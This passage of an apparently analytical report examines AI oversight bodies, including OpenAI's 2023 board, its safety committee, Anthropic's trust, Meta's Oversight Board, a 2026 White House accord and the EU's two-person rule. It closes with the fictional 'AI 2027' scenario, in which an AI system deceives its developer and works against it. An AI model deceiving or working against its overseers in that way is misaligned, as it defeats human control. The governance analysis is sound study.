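Discussion between different models doesn't always improve their answers, however. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), AI models that saw one another's reasoning switched from a right answer to a wrong one 45 times and from a wrong answer to a right one 43 times. The model whose errors had been least like the others' had the largest drop in accuracy, with 26 changes for the worse and 16 for the better. People may behave differently, but this result adds to the case for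 recording members' views before discussion starts.

An oversight body can keep its members' sources separate by giving the assistant to only some of them. *Why unequal AI access enhances team productivity* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment with 60 teams of two, in which both members, only one or neither could use AI. Teams with one AI user produced the best work and finished fastest. In the paper's analysis, unequal access led to more disagreement and tension, which increased cognitive diversity and in turn improved quality.

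The result is promising but hard to apply directly. The teams were temporary, and they worked on a task with a helpful AI rather than judging one that might mislead them. The member without AI may also have had to rely on what their teammate reported. A cautious version for a body of five would have at least two members form their first judgement without AI, while the others use assistants from different companies. The developer under review should not supply any of these assistants.

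### Losing the ability to check

Regular use of AI could also weaken the skills that members need to oversee it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people maintain expertise by doing the work that AI increasingly does for them. For example, after a hundred scans with an accurate AI tool, a radiologist gradually shifts from examining the image to confirming the tool's answer. A lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years might similarly become worse at noticing what a draft has left out.

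These illustrations don't measure lost skill. The article does cite flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots missed problems that an automated system had also missed, or followed its faulty prompts. Error rates were around 55%, even though the pilots had the information to catch the mistake. That shows excessive trust while the automation is running, which is different from a lasting loss of ability. For example, a clinician might trust an AI tool too much but still diagnose well without it.

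If members trust the AI too much, they can write down their own judgement before they see its answer. If they are instead losing skill, they need regular practice without it, as pilots do without the autopilot. An oversight body could have its technical members evaluate some models without AI each year, and compare their findings with those of members who used it.

Practising without AI has limits when the system is more capable than its overseers. The World Economic Forum article proposes asking whether the human could still do the job without the AI, but a growing share of the work that an oversight body must judge is work no member could ever have done alone. Members can still practise three narrower skills: tracing a claim to its source, designing a test that could prove it false, and recognising when they have not understood the answer.

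## The record of bodies that oversee AI companies

Several small bodies have had formal duties over AI companies, or over technology companies with similar problems. They are too few, and differ in too many ways, to compare statistically. But for each success or failure, one can still ask whether the body had unsuitable members, too little power or too little information.

| Body | Members | Expertise | Who appoints | Access | Powers | Record |
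|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, November 2023 | 6 | AI research, business, AI policy | Existing directors | Relied heavily on the chief executive | Could dismiss the chief executive | Dismissed Sam Altman, who returned within five days |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | 4 in late 2025; one has joined since | AI research, security, law, business | OpenAI Foundation's board | Company briefings on safety tests | Can delay a release | Treats its decisions as confidential |
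| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | 5 at first | Global development, policy, AI safety | Existing trustees | Notice of some major company decisions | Elects a majority of Anthropic's directors | Its appointees now hold a board majority |
| Expert panel in the 2025 Microsoft–OpenAI agreement | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Verifies whether OpenAI has reached a defined level of AI | No published verdict |
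| Meta's Oversight Board | 20 | Law, human rights, journalism, policy | Meta helped choose the first members; trustees now appoint | Mostly what Meta provides | Binding rulings on single posts; advice on policy | More than 200 rulings and 300 recommendations |
| Google's external advisory council, 2019 | 8 | AI research, ethics, policy, business | Google | None before it closed | Advice only | Closed after about a week |

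### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole company in 2023. Its six members were three company leaders (chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever) and three outsiders (entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, AI policy researcher Helen Toner and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora). On November 17, Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with the board.

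More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, its largest investor, unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed their letter too. Within five days, Altman had a deal to return, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep a seat.

Composition played some part in this. Three directors had left earlier in the year, and the board had not replaced them. Four votes were a majority on a board of six but would have been one short on a board of nine.

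The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned its vote. The decision collapsed because the board had no control over the staff and the main investor, who could have left it in charge of an almost empty company, and not because of the board's composition. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned share sale, and the board gave them few specific reasons to accept its decision. A body that may one day halt a release should therefore work out before it votes what evidence it can show to staff and investors.

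The board also had trouble getting information. Toner said in 2024 that it had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed Altman's firing for OpenAI. According to the company's summary, the firm found that the board fired him because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety. The episode therefore reveals little about whether a board can stop a dangerous release, but Toner's account is good evidence that overseers need sources of information other than the person they oversee.

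### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, less than ten days after dissolving its team for controlling superhuman AI. Altman, the chief executive, was one of the committee's first members, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions.

That September, Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter became chair. Kolter directs Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department and, according to OpenAI (2024), works mainly on AI safety and robustness. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. The Verge reported that company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and that the committee could delay a release until the company addressed its concerns.

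In 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Among other commitments, it promised California's attorney general that it would put safety ahead of financial considerations in safety decisions (Fortune, 2025). Kolter, the chair, sits on the foundation's board but not the corporation's, and so does not have a corporate director's duties. Kolter can still attend all of the corporation's board meetings and see the safety information it receives.

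The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano to the committee and made him a non-voting observer on the corporation's board. He had worked on AI standards for the US government and was one of the three researchers who proposed AI debate in 2018. With a second AI safety specialist, the committee is less likely to accept one person's technical mistake, though the two may still make some of the same mistakes because they come from the same research field. Christiano had also worked at OpenAI and been a trustee of Anthropic's Trust, which suggests that developers choose from a small group of people for these seats.

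Nobody outside OpenAI can judge how well the committee works. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether the committee had ever held up a release. In September 2026, OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying it did so because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Executives can make such a decision without a committee, so the decision doesn't show that the committee used its power. The committee could publish the number of releases it has delayed without revealing any model's weaknesses.

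A dispute in 2026 concerned the committee's sources of information. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee and two other internal bodies. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, argues that the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside safety organisations. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, during the investigation of a security incident.

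The letter gives only the researchers' side, and the dismissals may have been justified. Their warning still matters because people who work on safety often see risks before anyone else. If they stop reporting problems, even an expert committee with a veto will have to rely on management's briefings.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to hold the company to its mission. The trustees own a special class of shares that lets them elect directors but gives them no financial stake in the company. They also elect their own successors, so Anthropic's executives cannot simply replace a trustee who opposes them.

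The Trust's trustees cannot delay a model themselves, but they can elect directors who might. Their appointees include the technology executives Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that Trust-appointed directors now hold a majority on Anthropic's board. Anthropic doesn't publish how its directors vote, so outsiders can't tell whether the Trust's appointees vote differently from the others.

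Yoshino and Lemos call the Trust innovative but criticise its "near-total opacity". They object that its governing agreement was not public as of July 2026, when they wrote, that trustees serve one-year terms, and that shareholders can override the Trust in ways few people understand. Anthropic has said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

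The shareholders' power is the most serious of these weaknesses, because investors would most want to use it during a confrontation over an expensive delay. Because the trustees decide on renewals, the short terms matter less for independence from the company, but they could make a trustee reluctant to disagree with the others. The trustees also elect their own successors, which could lead them to choose people who think as they do.

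### A panel to decide whether OpenAI has reached AGI

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Before the agreement, OpenAI's board alone was to decide whether the company had reached AGI. The panel's decision could end some of Microsoft's rights, including its share of OpenAI's revenue.

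The companies' announcement left out almost everything needed to judge the panel, including its size, its decision rule and who would choose the experts. These details matter because both companies have money at stake. If each appointed the same number of members, the result could depend on one neutral member, as it often does in commercial arbitration, and one side could win by persuading that member.

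The panel would also differ from most oversight bodies in its task, which would be to judge whether a system meets the definition of AGI. Whether a system meets that definition doesn't determine whether it is safe to release, so experts in measuring AI abilities might do this job well without being suited to a release decision.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has by far the longest record, though it mainly reviews posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In July 2026 it had 20 members with varied political, cultural and professional backgrounds (Oversight Board, 2026), who together speak more than 30 languages (Oversight Board, *Get to Know Our Board Members*). This variety suits the work because a post's meaning can depend on local politics or slang. The Board has usually assigned cases to panels of five and let all members review the draft decision, which combines a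 small group's speed with a larger group's knowledge.

Meta has to follow the Board's rulings on individual posts and respond publicly to its recommendations. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, counted 326 recommendations that Meta had responded to by December 2025. According to Yoshino and Lemos, both Board members, Meta has fully or partly adopted about 75% of the Board's recommendations.

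That figure may overstate the Board's influence. It includes proposals that Meta only partly adopted, the Board may avoid proposing what Meta would refuse, and Meta may have planned some of the changes anyway. The Board's rulings are better evidence of its power because Meta must follow them even when it disagrees, but each one concerns only a small part of what Meta does.

In January 2025, Meta changed its policies on fact-checking and moderation without asking its Oversight Board. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that a coalition called for the Board's members to resign together. The Board could not stop the change because Meta had given it the final say on individual posts but not on the rules that govern billions of them. The members' qualifications made no difference. An AI company could similarly let an oversight body rule on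 individual complaints while keeping every release decision for itself.

The Board has also struggled to get information. In 2021, it criticised Facebook for not being fully forthcoming about a system that gave prominent users' posts extra review. Facebook had not mentioned the system when it asked the Board to rule on its suspension of Donald Trump. Journalists used leaked documents to reveal how large the system was. A larger Board would not have helped, because Facebook withheld the same facts from every member.

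Meta also pays for the Oversight Board, through a trust. The Board has thanked the company for additional funding, but AInauten's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reports that investment was dwindling and that Meta had so far not let the Board work with other companies. A trust can protect members from punishment for a particular ruling, but less so if the company can let the money run out.

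### Advisory councils at Google and Axon

Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019 and closed it about a week later. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. The Responsible AI Institute attributes the closure to criticism of the council's composition and lack of transparency.

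Composition explains this failure better than it explains any of the others. But the council closed before it gave any advice, so its closure isn't evidence of how well its members would have judged AI. Google had chosen people with different views but had no selection process that employees accepted as fair. Explaining publicly what each member would contribute might have helped, although some employees would probably have objected to James anyway.

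Axon makes Tasers and police cameras. In June 2022, nine of the 11 members of its AI ethics board resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them, according to *How to design an AI ethics board* by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier. Shortly before the announcement, most of the board had advised against a limited police trial of such drones. Axon paused the project after the resignations.

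The resignations seem to have achieved what the advice had not. But advisers can resign only once, and resigning works only if the public is paying attention. Afterwards, the company can appoint a more agreeable board or none at all.

### The 2026 White House commitments

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

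- Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to a schedule. By December 31, each company should form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum standards in place for those controls and aim to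 hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord assigns clear jobs but leaves membership to the companies. It sets no size, qualifications or terms for the internal team or the board committee. Each company hires its own auditor, an arrangement that produced many false reports in Gujarat. The committee must be "independent", but its members are directors, and some companies' leaders strongly influence who becomes a director. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes.

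The reporting lines are more promising because they let a committee compare separate accounts from the people running the controls, the internal team and an outside auditor. OpenAI's 2023 board would have benefited from this. But the comparison is useful only if the auditor collects its own evidence and at least one director understands the accounts well enough to notice when they conflict.

### A standards authority and embedded evaluators

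Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. They originally wanted a body under federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration.

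*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still undecided. The working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive, but the companies had not published how they would choose the authority's board.

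The companies modeled their plan on FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms on behalf of the industry. The US Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA, and public members must outnumber industry members on FINRA's board. The plan has no similar rules, so the companies could control both the auditors they hire and the body that decides who may be an auditor.

Some evaluators want to work inside the companies. An open letter of September 2026, signed by more than 200 people, asks all leading AI companies to embed independent evaluators, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce is a nonprofit that chairs the group of evaluators behind the letter. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the company's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

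The evaluators' independence is also in question. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that many of the group's 12 member organisations rely on related funders and share personnel. For instance, a member of METR's board was a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of another member organisation used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

These links make it less likely that three evaluators from this group would judge independently. The evaluators may have similar training and beliefs about which dangers matter most, so they could all neglect the same one. The links don't show that anyone reached a false conclusion, and shared funders with no stake in the companies might make evaluators more willing to criticise those companies. But a developer that hires several auditors should compare their funders, staff and methods before giving much weight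 to their agreement.

### Europe's two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act is one of the few legal rules on how many people must check an AI system's output. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, migration, border control or asylum work if they consider the rule disproportionate.

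The rule works like a requirement that both people agree before acting, because either can stop a wrongful arrest by refusing to confirm the match. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms a false match 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both wrongly confirm it only 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both trust the same confidence score, both wrongly confirm it 5.5% of the time.

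The second check also causes more true matches to be rejected. If each person wrongly rejects 10% of true matches and their errors are unrelated, requiring both to agree rejects 19%. That may be acceptable where a false match could lead to an innocent person's arrest, but less so in a search for a missing child.

Having the two people check separately therefore matters as much as having two people. The Act's introductory notes allow both people to belong to the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. They also suggest that it could be enough for the system to log the two checks. A log can show that two people pressed a button, but not that the second person looked at the images before seeing the first person's answer.

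The rule was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone the obligations for this class of system until December 2, 2027, so we don't yet know how well it works. The rule also covers a narrow task in which both people can look at the same two faces, so it offers little guidance on the right size for a body that decides whether to release a model.

### Designs for better bodies

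Schuett and colleagues (2023) examine what an AI ethics board should do, what legal form it should take, who should sit on it, how it should make decisions and what resources it needs. They start from a weakness of ordinary company boards. Directors often work part-time and depend on management for information, so they need an independent ally within the company. An ethics board could be that ally if it can report directly to the directors, ideally to their risk committee.

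They describe several jobs for such a board and explain how each could go wrong:

- **Overseeing releases.** Companies have a good opportunity to catch accidents and misuse before a release, but the board needs expertise, resources and preferably binding powers.
- **Helping to assess risks.** The board could commission an outside audit or try to break a safety filter itself. But other teams might then do less thorough checks because they expect the board to catch problems.
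- **Reviewing how the company manages risk.** This takes specific expertise that most members of an ethics board lack, and more time than part-time members may have.
- **Receiving reports from whistleblowers.** Employees must know about the channel and trust it, and at least one member should have relevant experience.

The paper's options are reasoned but untested, though later events support several of its points. The dismissed OpenAI researchers' letter suggests why overseers need a channel that staff trust. Axon's and Meta's boards had trouble when the companies acted without consulting them, so a charter should specify which decisions the company must bring to the body.

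Yoshino and Lemos propose stronger protections for members: funding the company cannot take back, fixed and staggered terms, and removal only for cause, so that the company cannot punish them for an unwelcome decision. They also want the body to control its own membership, apply standards the company cannot easily change, and publish its reasoning so that outsiders can criticise it. The company would have to respond publicly to both binding decisions and advice.

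Most of these protections address problems that real bodies have had. But publishing detailed reasons is harder when they concern an unreleased model's weaknesses, and a body that controls its own membership could fill itself with like-minded people. Yoshino and Lemos sit on a board that has shown interest in advising AI companies, so they have a reason to see its experience as transferable. The Oversight Board made its case to AI developers in an October 2026 open letter titled *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right*.

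Nossel's *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026) also draws on experience as a member of Meta's board to assess what effective AI oversight would require. Yoshino and Lemos cite Nossel's objection that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise users' rights. A body that can only compare a company's conduct with such a document may identify a breach but be unable to act on it.

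Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino (2026) discussed whether a body that chooses a few cases and sets precedents is a good model for AI. This approach can work for social media posts because one wrong ruling usually does limited harm, and later rulings can correct the principle. A dangerous AI release may be impossible to reverse, so a body that oversees releases needs to examine every major one beforehand.

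Other proposals would give the public a formal role. Just Security published a call for oversight boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and "user councils" to act together as a counterweight to companies and governments, on the grounds that neither can be trusted to protect the public.

The case for public members is strongest when a decision depends on how much risk people should accept, because technical experts have no special authority on that. It is weaker when the body must find hidden flaws or check a technical claim. A separate council can include many more people than a small body, and its members don't need access to secret information to say which risks they would accept. But a company can easily ignore a council that only gives advice. A public member with a vote has more power, but may depend on specialist colleagues to explain the evidence. Public members can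 also have hidden ties to industry, as some on US drug committees do.

### The committee in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a fictional scenario with two endings. In it, a leading AI company finds evidence that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against it, and someone leaks the news. A committee of company leaders and government officials must then decide whether to keep using the system while a Chinese rival is only months behind.

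In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and AI systems eventually wipe out humanity. In the other, it votes 8–2 to slow down. It restricts how copies of Agent-4 can communicate, brings in outside researchers, and confirms that the system has been deceiving the company.

The scenario is a thought experiment with invented votes, so it can't show how often real committees would make either choice. The committee also has the same members and sees the same evidence in both endings, and four changed votes are enough to reverse the decision. The evidence against Agent-4 is worrying but inconclusive, so the decision depends largely on how much risk each member will accept to stay ahead in the race with China, which every member's organisation wants to win.

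The scenario also describes a danger that better judgement would not remove. Even in the ending where the committee slows down, a few people gain control of extremely powerful AI. A body with strong powers over an AI system may therefore need oversight itself.

People designing a real oversight body could use the story as an exercise. They could give the proposed members the same evidence and see whether anyone asks for outside researchers before the vote, and whether the charter would let them in.
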